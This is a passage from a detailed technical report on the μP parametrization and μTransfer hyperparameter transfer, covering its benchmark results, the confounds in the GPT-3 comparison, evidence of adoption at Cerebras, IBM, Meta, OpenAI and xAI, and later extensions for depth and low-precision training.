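| Copying from a proxy under SP | 64 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| μTransfer | 64 | 35.27 | 35.33 | 35.53 |

μTransfer mainly improved the results of unlucky searches, raising the lower quartile by 1.65 points but the best result by only 0.08. Its median search scored just below the 35.40 achieved by the default settings in fairseq, the translation software the team used. The team presumed that fairseq's developers had tuned those defaults heavily.

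Tuning the target model directly did slightly better than μTransfer when both methods had the same number of trials, although the gap closed as that number rose. μTransfer's advantage is therefore that each trial uses less compute. In Microsoft's *µTransfer*, the 2022 blog post announcing the work, the researchers estimated that the method made tuning about ten times as compute-efficient on this benchmark.

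The next test was WMT14, a larger benchmark for translating English into German. The target had 211 million parameters and the proxy 15 million, so the same amount of compute allowed 3 trials on the target or 64 on the proxy. The team ran three searches with each method. Two of the three direct searches diverged and the other scored 25.69, while μTransfer scored between 25.94 and 26.42. The default settings scored 26.40.

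Three random trials are a weak baseline. A real team with such a small budget would start from settings that had worked before, and μTransfer roughly matched such settings on both benchmarks but did not clearly beat them. The method is still useful for a new design, which has no trusted defaults.

### One search for two sizes of BERT

BERT is a language model from 2018 that learns by filling in missing words. The team wanted to tune its two standard sizes, with 110 million and 350 million parameters, using a single 13-million-parameter proxy. The proxy had 10 layers, each 256 units wide, so this test involved depth as well as width.

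They searched six settings, trying 256 of the 16,875 combinations in the grid. Each proxy run lasted 100,000 steps instead of a million, and each step took about 1/22 as much compute as a step of BERT-large. One trial therefore took about 1/220 of the compute of a full BERT-large run, and the whole search took about as much as training BERT-large once.

| Model | Test loss with published settings | Test loss with μTransfer |
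|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110M | 1.995 | 1.970 |
| BERT-large, 350M | 1.731 | 1.683 |

BERT-large's accuracy also rose slightly, from 86.3 to 87.0 per cent at judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 90.9 to 91.4 per cent at spotting duplicate questions. The larger model gained about twice as much as the smaller one. This fits the team's expectation that large models are the worst tuned because tuning them costs the most, but two models are too few to establish it. Copying the proxy's settings under standard parametrization (SP) made training diverge at both sizes.

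The search was also easier because the team chose ranges that included the settings BERT-large already used. Developers of a new architecture would not know so well where to centre the ranges.

μP made less difference in the image networks tested. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the team tuned a network at an eighth of its full width and copied the settings to the full-width version. It classified 77.16 per cent of the images correctly under μP and 76.75 per cent under SP. A similar test on CIFAR-10 gave 95.29 and 94.86 per cent. Copying the settings under SP instead of μP lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in these tests, whereas it had ruined the run in the language and translation models.

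### GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters

The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The team cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left a proxy with about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer than the target. They ran 467 random trials on this proxy, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens of text and 117 on 16 billion. Of these, 101 diverged. The search used about 7 per cent as much compute as training the target.

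The learning rate and the size of the initial weights mattered most. The team set the learning rate to 0.006, multiplied the initial weights by 2.5 and the embeddings by 10, and left the other multipliers at 1. Similar settings worked best in the shorter and longer trials, which the team took as evidence that short runs were good enough for tuning. But the longer trials used only four times as many tokens as the shorter ones, and the target model would train on 300 billion tokens, nearly nineteen times as many as the longer trials.

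As a baseline, the team re-ran the training with OpenAI's 2020 hyperparameters and the newer code. The μTransfer model reached a validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for the re-run. The team also tested both models on 32 tasks, each with no worked examples in the prompt, with one, and with several. The μTransfer model scored higher in 83 of these 96 comparisons and lower in 11.

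This is a consistent advantage, but the models differed in more than their hyperparameters:

| | μTransfer model | Re-run | Original GPT-3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | relative | absolute | absolute |
| Number format | 32-bit (FP32) | 16-bit (FP16) | 16-bit (FP16) |
| Learning rate decay | linear, to zero | cosine, to zero | cosine, to a tenth of the peak |

The mismatch in attention was a mistake. Absolute attention adds a marker for each token's place in the text, while relative attention uses the distance between two tokens. The team had meant to use relative attention in the re-run as well, and noticed the mistake only after finishing all the experiments. The March 2022 version of *Tensor Programs V* disclosed it, but the main text of the NeurIPS version had not mentioned it. OpenAI had presumably adopted relative attention because it worked better, so the mismatch may account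 for some of the gain.

With 16-bit numbers, the μTransfer model kept diverging because some values in the gradient calculation became too small to represent, so the team switched to 32-bit numbers. They suspected that μTransfer had led to more aggressive settings, including a higher learning rate for many of the weights. They lacked the computing power to re-run the baseline in 32-bit, so nobody knows how much the extra precision helped. 32-bit numbers also take up twice the memory, and most AI chips process them more slowly, which a count of operations doesn't reflect.

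The change of schedule is easier to defend because linear decay beat cosine decay on the proxy, and the team copied it to the target like any other hyperparameter. It can therefore be counted as part of what μTransfer achieved, although a developer could also switch to linear decay without μP. The μTransfer model appeared to trail the re-run in the middle of training and pulled ahead once its learning rate had fallen to zero. This is consistent with a better schedule, a higher learning rate or both.

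Even without these mismatches, the experiment would compare a model tuned over 467 trials with one that received no new tuning. It tests μTransfer as a whole against OpenAI's 2020 settings and cannot isolate μP's contribution. μTransfer also improved BERT's results, with no such mismatches reported. Better tuning therefore probably explains part of the GPT-3 gain, but the available evidence does not show how much.

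### Did it match a model twice its size?

Yang (2021), in *Renormalizing the optimal hyperparameters of a neural network*, the abstract of a talk that December, wrote that the tuned model performed comparably to the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, "effectively doubling the model size". The task scores in *Tensor Programs V* make it possible to check this:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Tasks on which the tuned 6.7B model did better | Tasks on which the 13B model did better | Ties |
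|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| One | 21 | 10 | 1 |
| Several | 15 | 17 | 0 |

Many of the differences are small, so "comparable" is a fair description overall. But the smaller model's lead disappears when the prompt contains several examples, and learning from such examples was the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. Some of the smaller model's largest wins without examples are also weak evidence of general ability. Translating English into French, it scored 29.6 BLEU to the 13B model's 15.3, but with a single example the 13B model led by 30.1 to 28.8. This jump suggests that the 13B model could already translate and had mainly failed to recognise the task.

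LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, produced the clearest result in the other direction. With several examples in the prompt, the tuned model got 74.7 per cent right, below the 13B model (81.3 per cent) and both untuned models of its own size (77.1 per cent for the re-run and 79.1 per cent for the original). With one example or none, it beat all three. *Tensor Programs V* reports the figures without explaining the reversal. The team noted that these prompt-based scores vary a lot by chance, but a loss to all three models is hard to dismiss as noise.

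The 13B model also used absolute attention, 16-bit numbers and the 2020 schedule, so the claim of a doubling has the same confounds as the comparison with the re-run. The claim accurately describes how these two models scored, but it does not show that μTransfer alone had the same effect as doubling the model's size. By July 2023, Yang was describing the result as holding "with some asterisks" in *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in large scale deep learning* (2023).

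### What the team did not expect to transfer

The theory covers only transfer across width. For everything else, the team relied on experiments or advised against copying.

| Settings | Transfer, according to *Tensor Programs V* |
|---|---|
| Learning rate and schedule, momentum, initial weight size, multipliers | across width, with support from both theory and experiments |
| The same settings | across depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, with support from experiments only |
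| Dropout, weight decay and other regularization | not reliably |

Regularization stops a network from memorising its training data. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, and weight decay steadily shrinks the weights. The right amount of regularization depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, and μP does not account for the data. The team therefore did not recommend μTransfer for fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained model using a small dataset. They hand-picked the settings when they fine-tuned BERT. They also warned that settings found by searching on one kind of data might not work for another.

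Even in pretraining, hyperparameters did not always transfer across depth. The best initial weight size changed with the number of layers, although keeping it fixed worked well enough in the BERT test. Transfer across depth worked in transformers that normalize the signal before each block of layers, but generally failed in those that normalize it afterwards, as the original 2017 transformer did.

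### Why the best settings settle before the loss

Another GPT-3 experiment illustrates the theoretical puzzle behind μTransfer. The team trained four-layer versions of GPT-3 at widths from 256 to 32,768 with one fixed set of hyperparameters. Except for a brief period early in training, wider models always did at least as well as narrower ones. The loss was still improving at widths far above 256, yet a width of 256 was enough to find good hyperparameters for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

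The paper describes the best hyperparameters as a coarse property of a network and the function it learns as a fine detail. This restates the puzzle in physics terms but does not solve it, so the theory could not predict where else such useful transfer would occur, or how narrow a proxy could safely be.

### A tool for acceleration

Microsoft announced μTransfer to a wider audience on 8 March 2022. Its researchers compared their theory to the aerodynamics and celestial mechanics behind a space launch, which nobody could plan by trial and error alone. They hoped the technique would "accelerate research on enormous neural networks" such as GPT-3 and its possible successors. They said they had approached OpenAI because they expected the largest models to benefit most. They disclosed that the GPT-3 models differed in attention but did not mention that they also differed in number format and schedule.

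The post also quoted Colin Raffel, a co-creator of Google's T5 language models, who said that μP removed "some of the black magic" from scaling up. T5 had been somewhat puzzling because its developers had used the same hyperparameters for models from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI had to lower GPT-3's learning rate as size increased. *Tensor Programs V* attributes this partly to T5's optimizer, which makes smaller changes to each weight in wider layers and so comes closer than Adam to the scaling that μP requires.

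Yang made the case more boldly in his talks. In *Tuning GPT-3 on a Single GPU via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*, given at New York University, Yang (2022) said that a single graphics chip was enough to tune GPT-3, though far too small to train it. His December 2021 slides for *Tensor Programs V* compared large models to the Manhattan Project and the space programme, and described a "modern space race" between corporations and nation-states. He argued that theorists were crucial to this race because a single training run could cost more than $10 million.

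The NeurIPS version of *Tensor Programs V*, published the same month, says that better tuning would give organizations large and small more performance for their money, and adds: "We do not foresee any direct negative societal impact." Neither the paper nor the blog post gives safety as a reason for the work. The stated purpose was to make large models cheaper to tune and better at a given cost.

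## 2023–2026: which companies use it, and how we know

μP could only speed up AI progress if developers used it, and it matters which ones did. A company far behind the frontier can save money with μP without making the best models any better. Unfortunately, the evidence is strongest where it matters least. Developers of small models have often described their use of μP in detail, while the companies with the largest models disclose little about how they train them.

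The table lists the main cases, from the firmest evidence to the weakest.

| Model | Developer, year | Parameters | Proxy model, and what it was used to set | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, μP versions | Cerebras, 2023 | 111M to 2.7B | 40M: learning rate, initial weight size, embedding multiplier | Technical report and code |
| BTLM-3B-8K | Cerebras, 2023 | 2.6B | 40M: the same three, plus an output multiplier | Technical report |
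| YuLan-Mini | Renmin University of China, 2024 | 2.4B | 50M: learning rate, batch size and others | Technical report |
| Phi-3-small | Microsoft, 2024 | 7B | Size and settings not given | Technical report |
| Granite 3.0 | IBM, 2024 | 2B and 8B | Not visible in the files | Released configuration files |
| Llama 4 | Meta, 2025 | 109B and 400B | Size not given: learning rates and initial weight sizes | Company post on "MetaP", with no mention of μP |
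| Grok-1 | xAI, 2024 | 314B | Unknown | Outsiders' reading of released code |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Outsiders' reading of a reference list |

### Cerebras-GPT

The most detailed public comparison of μP with SP comes from the chip company Cerebras. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven GPT-3-style models under SP, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, using about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier DeepMind research had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

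The team chose learning rates in line with earlier work. Some runs became unstable, and working around the instability meant abandoning settings known to be good. The finished models' losses also scattered around the smooth trend expected between loss and compute. The team therefore retrained the five smaller sizes with μP.

They tuned a proxy with 40 million parameters, 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The search consisted of 200 random trials of 600 million tokens each, which together took about 3 per cent of the compute needed to train the 2.7B model once. They settled on a learning rate of 0.006, an initial standard deviation of 0.08 and a multiplier of 10 on the embeddings. The GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V* used the same learning rate and multiplier, although the two teams trained on different data.

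All five μP models used a base learning rate of 0.006 without further tuning. μP's width scaling reduced the learning rate for hidden weights to 0.002 in the 111M model and 0.0006 in the 2.7B model.

The last two columns below use Cerebras's published formula to compare each model's loss with the trend for the SP models. A negative figure means the loss is lower than the trend predicts.

| Size | SP learning rate | SP loss | μP loss | SP model against trend | μP model against trend |
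|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 0.0006 | 2.608 | 2.588 | +0.3% | −0.5% |
| 256M | 0.0006 | 2.349 | 2.359 | −0.9% | −0.5% |
| 590M | 0.0002 | 2.181 | 2.155 | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| 1.3B | 0.0002 | 1.997 | 1.984 | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| 2.7B | 0.0002 | 1.834 | 1.846 | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| 6.7B | 0.00012 | 1.704 | – | +1.0% | – |
| 13B | 0.00012 | 1.572 | – | −0.6% | – |

Cerebras reported that μP lowered the loss by an average of 0.43 per cent, the mean of the last column. Compared with their SP counterparts, the μP models had a loss only 0.31 per cent lower on average, and it was higher at two of the five sizes, including the largest. On seven tests of common sense reasoning, the μP models scored 1.7 per cent higher in relative terms, but the two 2.7B models scored almost the same, 46.1 per cent for μP and 46.2 for SP.

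Dey and colleagues thought they had been lucky with the settings of the 2.7B SP model, and the table suggests that the luck came from how Cerebras lowered the SP learning rate in steps as models got larger. Among the models trained at each rate, the smallest did worse than the trend and the largest did better. The rate fell to a third of its previous value at 590M, where it was probably too low, but it seems to have suited the 2.7B model well. μP lost to SP only at 256M and 2.7B, the last sizes before the SP rate dropped again.

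This explanation is uncertain because batch sizes and decay schedules also changed between model sizes. If it is right, most of μP's advantage came from avoiding badly chosen learning rates. Carefully tuning every SP model would also have avoided them, but would have taken much more compute.

The regularity of the μP results may matter more than the lower loss, because such a smooth trend lets a developer forecast a large model's loss from small models. Cerebras put the standard deviation of the μP models around the trend at 0.04 per cent, against 0.66 per cent for SP. The published losses and formula give a figure nearer 0.1 per cent for μP, still a large improvement. But Cerebras also found that changing only the random seeds moved a model's loss by around 0.35 per cent. Five models that each varied that much would rarely fit a trend so closely, so the fit was probably partly luck.

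Cerebras also relaxed one of the tuning rules. *Tensor Programs V* had used large batches for the proxy, sized to suit the target model. Cerebras found that the proxy's batch only has to be larger than its own critical batch size, the point beyond which bigger batches bring little benefit. For any model trained with batches below its critical size, the team advised cutting the learning rate in proportion.

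Cerebras did not train μP versions of the 6.7B and 13B models, so its flagship used SP. However, Chickering (2025), in *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice*, cites a 2023 paper by Dey and colleagues as validating μP up to 13 billion parameters. That figure may instead describe Jais, an Arabic and English model that Cerebras built later that year with partners in Abu Dhabi. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) gives the model's size as 13 billion parameters, and the model's released code includes μP's scaling factors.

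### Later models

Cerebras soon used μP for a main release, BTLM-3B-8K, which the OpenTensor Foundation commissioned. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 627 billion tokens. Dey, Soboleva and colleagues (*BTLM-3B-8K*, 2023) ran a new random search on a 40M proxy, this time making sure the batch was large enough. The best base learning rate was 0.012, twice the earlier value. The loss spiked only twice during the full training run and recovered both times. The team credited μP for this stability, although they had no SP run for comparison.

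BTLM matched some 7B models that had taken more than three times as much compute to train. In its guide, EleutherAI lists this result among the benefits of μP. But the BTLM team also tested its changes one at a time on a 111M model, and these tests give μP a smaller part:

| Change to the training recipe | Further reduction in loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Letting the learning rate decay to 0.85% of its peak, not 10% | 2.43 |
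| New activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.34 |
| New way of encoding word positions (ALiBi) | 1.22 |
| Larger batch | −0.04 |
| New μP hyperparameters | 0.41 |
| Total | 5.36 |

The baseline already used μP with the Cerebras-GPT settings, so the 0.41 points measure the effect of a second round of tuning, not of the switch from SP. μP may still have helped by making it safer to test the other changes on a small model and then apply them to a model more than 20 times as large.

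Microsoft, where Yang and Hu developed μP, reported using it for Phi-3-small in the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). This 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of width 4,096, the same dimensions as the GPT-3 model in *Tensor Programs V*, but it was trained on 4.8 trillion tokens, 16 times as many. Microsoft attributed better performance and stability to the combination of μP and a new activation function, so the contribution of each is unknown. The company did not mention using μP for the 3.8B Phi-3-mini or the 14B Phi-3-medium, so it does not seem to have made μP its standard method.

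*YuLan-Mini* (2024) describes how a team at Renmin University of China came to use μP for a 2.4B model. The team first chose a training set-up on a 50M proxy and moved it to the full-size model, which was still unstable. They then adopted μP, with scaling rules for depth as well as width. The paper names Cerebras-GPT and MiniCPM, a 2024 family of small models from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, as typical earlier uses of μP in which the best learning rate had stayed fairly constant across model sizes.

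Apple reported using a simplified version of μP for its 2024 foundation models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used a customised version for its 2025 Falcon-H1 models, the largest of which has 34 billion parameters.

Specialists have disagreed about how widely μP is used. In September 2024, EleutherAI and Cerebras wrote that its difficult mathematics and implementation had limited adoption. Eight months later, *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) described μP as "widely adopted" for pretraining language models and cited seven works in support, including *Tensor Programs V* itself.

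Some developers have tried μP and decided against it. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) describes a trial on models trained on records of user actions, with about 10 million to 500 million parameters. Under μP, the best learning rate was 0.01 at three of the four sizes and varied by a factor of two overall, versus a factor of five under the usual set-up. But the usual set-up had a lower loss at every size, and the developers used it for the rest of their work.

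### What released code can show

Two companies have built μP into the software they use for training. Cerebras' *Train an LLM using Maximal Update Parameterization* explains how customers can use it for model designs including GPT-3, Llama and Falcon. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, announced in *In awe at the scale of these tensors* that it had added a variant called u-μP to its official code for large-scale training. Maintaining this code suggests that the companies find the method useful, but we can't tell from it which models they trained with μP.

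Configuration files, which developers release with a model so that other people's software can run it, can be more informative. The files for IBM's Granite 3.0 contain several multipliers. The 2B model has a width of 2,048 and divides its output by 8, and the 8B model has a width of 4,096 and divides its output by 16. In both cases the divisor is the width divided by 256, the base width that most work on μP has settled on, according to *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2024). Both models also divide their attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors rather than by its square root. These are μP's rules, and it seems unlikely that anyone would arrive at the same combination by accident.

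### Is Meta's MetaP the same thing?

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the network. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses 17 billion for any one token. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training.

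Meta wrote in its announcement *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that it had developed a new technique, MetaP, and used it to set hyperparameters "such as per-layer learning rates and initialization scales". It found that the chosen values transferred well across batch size, width, depth and number of training tokens.

MetaP sets the learning rate and initialization scale of each layer, which are exactly what μP controls, and its name seems to allude to μP. But Meta did not mention μP, and it claimed that settings transfer across more than width, while the theory in *Tensor Programs V* covers only width. Meta did not publish the scaling rules, a comparison with SP, or the size of the models it tuned. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later set of notes on the models, repeats Meta's description without adding to it.

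MetaP is probably μP with extensions for depth, batch size and training length, which other researchers were also developing at the time. If so, Meta has used μP on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It would still be unclear how much μP helped, because Meta also changed the architecture, data and number format in the same generation of models.

### OpenAI

Blake and colleagues, who developed u-μP at Aleph Alpha and the British chip company Graphcore, wrote in 2024 that there were "indications" of μP in the most advanced language models. In a footnote, they noted that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists *Tensor Programs V* in its references but never cites it in the text, and that the code for xAI's Grok contains multipliers that suggest μP.

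The stray reference is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI may have cut a passage about tuning that cited the paper, or someone may have added the paper as background reading. OpenAI said in the same report that it would not describe the model's size, training compute or training method.

The overlap in staff between *Tensor Programs V* and GPT-4 is stronger evidence. *Tensor Programs V* had five OpenAI co-authors: Igor Babuschkin, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi, Nick Ryder and Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 list Pachocki as overall lead for pretraining, Ryder as lead for architecture and data, and Sidor and Farhi in senior optimization roles. So several of the people responsible for training GPT-4 had already seen μTransfer work on GPT-3.

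OpenAI also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A forecast over such a range needs small models whose losses follow a smooth trend. Cerebras obtained such a trend with μP, but a company with OpenAI's resources could instead have tuned models at several sizes and fitted a curve to the best settings.

This evidence makes it likely that OpenAI used μP or something derived from it for GPT-4. There is much less evidence about its later models. Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, so people there probably still know the method, but the company may have found something better since.

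### xAI

Yang left Microsoft and co-founded xAI with Elon Musk and others in March 2023. When the company announced its launch that July, he wrote that a theory of large neural networks would be central to advancing AI. One would expect xAI to use μP, since Yang invented it.

The Grok code adds less to this than Blake and colleagues' footnote suggests. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, and systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* gives its size as 314 billion parameters. The accompanying code has three multipliers of the kind that μP uses, but two of their values have an older explanation:

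| Multiplier in Grok-1 | Value | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| On the embeddings | 78.38 | Square root of the model's width, 6,144 |
| On the attention scores | 0.0884 | 1 divided by the square root of 128, the length of the query and key vectors |
| On the output | 0.577 | 1 divided by the square root of 3 |

The rules for the embeddings and the attention scores date back to the original transformer of 2017. Only the output multiplier is unusual, and its value of 0.577 does not match the simple rule that IBM followed with Granite. The developer could still have used μP, because its rules can be written in several equivalent ways. They also specify only how the attention multiplier should change if the vectors get longer, so a developer who keeps the length at 128 can use either version. The code is only for running the finished model, so it leaves out the initialization and the learning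 rates, which would show whether the developer used μP.

Specialists outside these companies do not seem to have firmer evidence. In a guide last updated in February 2026, Chickering refers only to "anecdotal rumors" that several frontier labs use μP at much larger scales than those in published work. If xAI or Yang had plainly confirmed that xAI uses μP, people who work on μP would presumably cite that instead of inferring it from multipliers.

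### Where the authors went

Yang, at Microsoft, and Babuschkin, at OpenAI, both helped write *Tensor Programs V*. Within about a year of the paper's fuller release, they had helped to start a competitor, xAI. Babuschkin had also worked at DeepMind. Another xAI founder, Jimmy Ba, co-invented the Adam optimizer.

Babuschkin left xAI in August 2025 to start an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures, which he said would support research on AI safety. Yang stepped back from day-to-day work at xAI in January 2026, and SpaceX acquired xAI the following month.

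These moves bear on whether anyone could have contained the method. Microsoft published the paper and the code, but even if it had kept them secret, OpenAI would have had the method because its staff helped test it, and xAI's founders would have arrived with detailed knowledge of it. Confidentiality agreements might have slowed the spread, but they are hard to enforce when the secret is a short table of scaling rules that an expert can remember.

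### What secrecy hides

The public record is a biased sample of who uses μP. Cerebras sells computers for training AI and gains customers by publishing recipes that work on them. University groups publish as part of their job. A frontier company that finds a better way to set hyperparameters has good commercial reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of confirmed cases at the frontier is only weak evidence that μP is rare there.

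Even if OpenAI or xAI said plainly that it used μP, we still wouldn't know the most important thing, which is how much the method sped up its work. Estimating that would require knowing what the company would have done without μP and how well that would have worked. The companies may have run such comparisons on small models, but they are unlikely to have trained a frontier model twice to make one.

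There is better evidence that large developers can manage without μP. The large models whose learning rates EleutherAI compared, from GPT-3 to LLaMA, all used standard parametrization. Most are too old to show that their developers rejected μP, but Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, almost a year after the full version of *Tensor Programs V* appeared.

More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have both reported finding the best learning rates for small models and using a fitted formula to extrapolate to large ones. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, by Kalra and Barkeshli, treats such formulas and parametrizations like μP as the two main ways to transfer hyperparameters. DeepSeek and Qwen have produced some of the strongest open models, so μP is evidently not required to compete near the frontier.

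## 2023–2026: where transfer failed and how it was repaired

Some developers followed μP's rules exactly and still found that the best learning rate drifted as their models got wider. Lucas Lingle reported this for modern language models in 2024, and Blake and colleagues worked out why settings had transferred so much better for the small transformers in *Tensor Programs V*. Those models had trained at a constant learning rate, with many passes over the same small set of Wikipedia text. Settings transferred well when Blake and colleagues repeated that set-up, but the drift came back when they switched to the standard recipe for a Llama-style model, which lowers the learning rate during training and makes fewer passes over the text.

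Blake and colleagues restored transfer by removing the trainable parameters from the normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, and by changing how weight decay depends on the learning rate. Both ideas came from other researchers' experiments, not from infinite-width theory. In that theory, width grows while depth, training length, batch size and vocabulary stay fixed, but developers usually increase several of these together. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers addressed these mismatches mostly one at a time.

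### Depth

Each block in a transformer computes a correction to the signal and adds it to what came before:

h(new) = h + c × F(h)

Here h is the signal, F is the block and c is the residual multiplier. SP and plain μP both set c to 1 regardless of depth, so sums over depth grow much as sums over width do. The corrections from L untrained blocks add up to order √L, while learned changes tend to reinforce one another and add up to order L. Settings tuned on a shallow model therefore work poorly on a deep one. Shrinking c as L grows solves this, but researchers disagreed about whether it should shrink as 1/√L or 1/L.

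In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued for multiplying each residual block's output by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks. Their rule, Depth-μP, also scales Adam's learning rate by 1/√L. At the start of training, the blocks' contributions are independent and of size 1/√L, so the size of their sum doesn't depend on L. A training step changes each block's weights in proportion to 1/√L, and the multiplier reduces the effect on the block's output to 1/L. These changes are aligned, so the size of their sum doesn't depend on L either.

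A multiplier of 1/L with a learning rate that does not depend on depth is also stable. Yang and colleagues rejected it because neighbouring blocks would produce nearly the same output, which they called a loss of feature diversity. They proved that Depth-μP is the best rule of its kind for networks whose blocks each have one layer of weights, and used it to train networks with thousands of blocks.

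Yang and colleagues argued that in transformers, whose blocks contain at least two layers of weights, the best hyperparameters would shift with depth under any such rule. They observed this shift in a transformer trained on web text.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that 1/L works after all. The team came from Cerebras and several universities, and it built on earlier theory by Blake Bordelon and colleagues that had already favoured 1/L. To see why the two rules differ, take a block that multiplies the signal by two weight matrices, W₁ and then W₂. After one training step, the product becomes

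(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

The last term exists only because both matrices changed. The table gives the size of these effects once all L blocks have contributed.

| Source of the change | c = 1/√L, Adam learning rate proportional to 1/√L | c = 1/L, Adam learning rate constant |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix changing at a time | constant | constant |
| Both matrices changing together | proportional to 1/√L | constant |

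Under the 1/√L rule, going from 2 blocks to 128 cuts the joint effect to an eighth. A very deep network then responds almost linearly to its weights, a milder form of the problem with the kernel regime. A shallow network doesn't have this problem, so its best settings may not suit the deep one. Dey and colleagues called the 1/L rule CompleteP because it keeps every layer's learning fully nonlinear at any depth. They also worked out matching rules for biases, normalization layers, weight decay and a small constant in Adam.

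In their tests on models with 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and initial weight size steady. They then trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, in two shapes:

| Shape | Loss, plain μP | Loss, 1/√L rule | Loss, CompleteP | Compute CompleteP saved relative to μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
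| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The shallower shape was the most efficient one, so 11.8 per cent is the more relevant figure for most developers. Even that may overstate CompleteP's benefit, because Dey and colleagues tuned on models with only two layers, which put plain μP at a disadvantage. A developer can avoid much of the mismatch by making the proxy as deep as the target, and Cerebras had used a 32-layer proxy for Cerebras-GPT in 2023. For such a developer, CompleteP would mainly reduce the compute needed for tuning, since a two-layer proxy needs about a sixteenth of the compute of a 32-layer one of the same width.

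CompleteP also makes deeper, narrower models worth building. Many developers make a model's width about 100 times its number of layers, following a 2020 study that used SP. The study's deep models were badly tuned, so it may have underestimated them. Under CompleteP, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed within 1 per cent of the best loss at width-to-depth ratios as low as 12, compared with about 39 under plain μP.

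Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, explained why the two camps had disagreed. They analyzed how much a matrix can stretch a vector, measured by the typical size of the vector's entries. For width alone, Yang and others had shown in 2023 that μP amounts to requiring that the stretch of each layer's weights, and of each update to them, not depend on width. Zheng and colleagues extended this to depth. In a block with two matrices, the product of c and the two stretches should be about 1/L, even when one or both matrices are replaced by their updates. With the usual μP initialization, these conditions force c to be 1/L. A single-layer block has no condition involving two matrices jointly, so c can be anything up to 1/√L. The positive result in *Tensor Programs VI* therefore stands for the networks it covered, and only its pessimistic conclusion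 about transformers was wrong.

The derivation needs little more than elementary linear algebra and probability, whereas *Tensor Programs VI* relied on the full Tensor Programs framework. In tests on GPT-2-style models, the CompleteP-style rules transferred, while the Depth-μP-style rules often failed. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived CompleteP's scaling for depth and weight decay differently, defining feature learning by a condition on the stretch of the weights.

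### Low precision

The large GPT-3 model in *Tensor Programs V* diverged with 16-bit numbers, even though μP should keep a network's internal values steady as width grows. μP doesn't determine how large those values are. A gradient of one hundred-millionth at every width is compatible with μP, but that 16-bit format rounds it to zero.

Blake and colleagues fixed this by combining μP with Unit Scaling, an earlier method for low-precision training. Unit Scaling multiplies the result of each operation by a fixed factor so that weights, activations and gradients start with a variance of 1, near the middle of the range a number format can represent. μP stops the activations from drifting out of that range as the model gets wider.

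The two methods are easy to combine because μP's rules can be rewritten without changing the network. At a width of 4,096, μP starts hidden weights with a standard deviation of 1/64 and divides their learning rate by 4,096. The combined method, u-μP, starts them with a standard deviation of 1, multiplies the layer's output by 1/64 and divides the learning rate by 64. With Adam, the two versions learn identically, but the numbers in the second are much easier to store.

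This argument covers only the start of training. Blake and colleagues measured real runs and found that a few quantities grow a lot later on, so they kept the operations involving these in higher precision. They ran the rest, about 70 per cent of the matrix multiplication in each block, in an 8-bit format. They trained models with about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, and using 8-bit did not significantly increase the loss. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the 8-bit model averaged 46.5 per cent on six benchmarks, the 16-bit model 46.4 per cent and a 16-bit SP model 45.3 per cent.

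These results are good evidence that u-μP makes 8-bit training simple, but weaker evidence that it makes better models. The SP model had a lower loss for most of training, and u-μP caught up only towards the end. The SP runs also used a learning rate that fell in inverse proportion to width, so they already had part of μP's benefit.

u-μP made tuning simpler as well. Under μP, the best learning rate depends on the initial size of the weights, which is one reason developers search many settings at once. Blake and colleagues removed that setting and redefined several others so that they interact less. In their smaller experiments, nine runs that varied only the learning rate came close to the best loss. Plain μP still needed a search over other settings to get a reasonable result.

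### Embeddings

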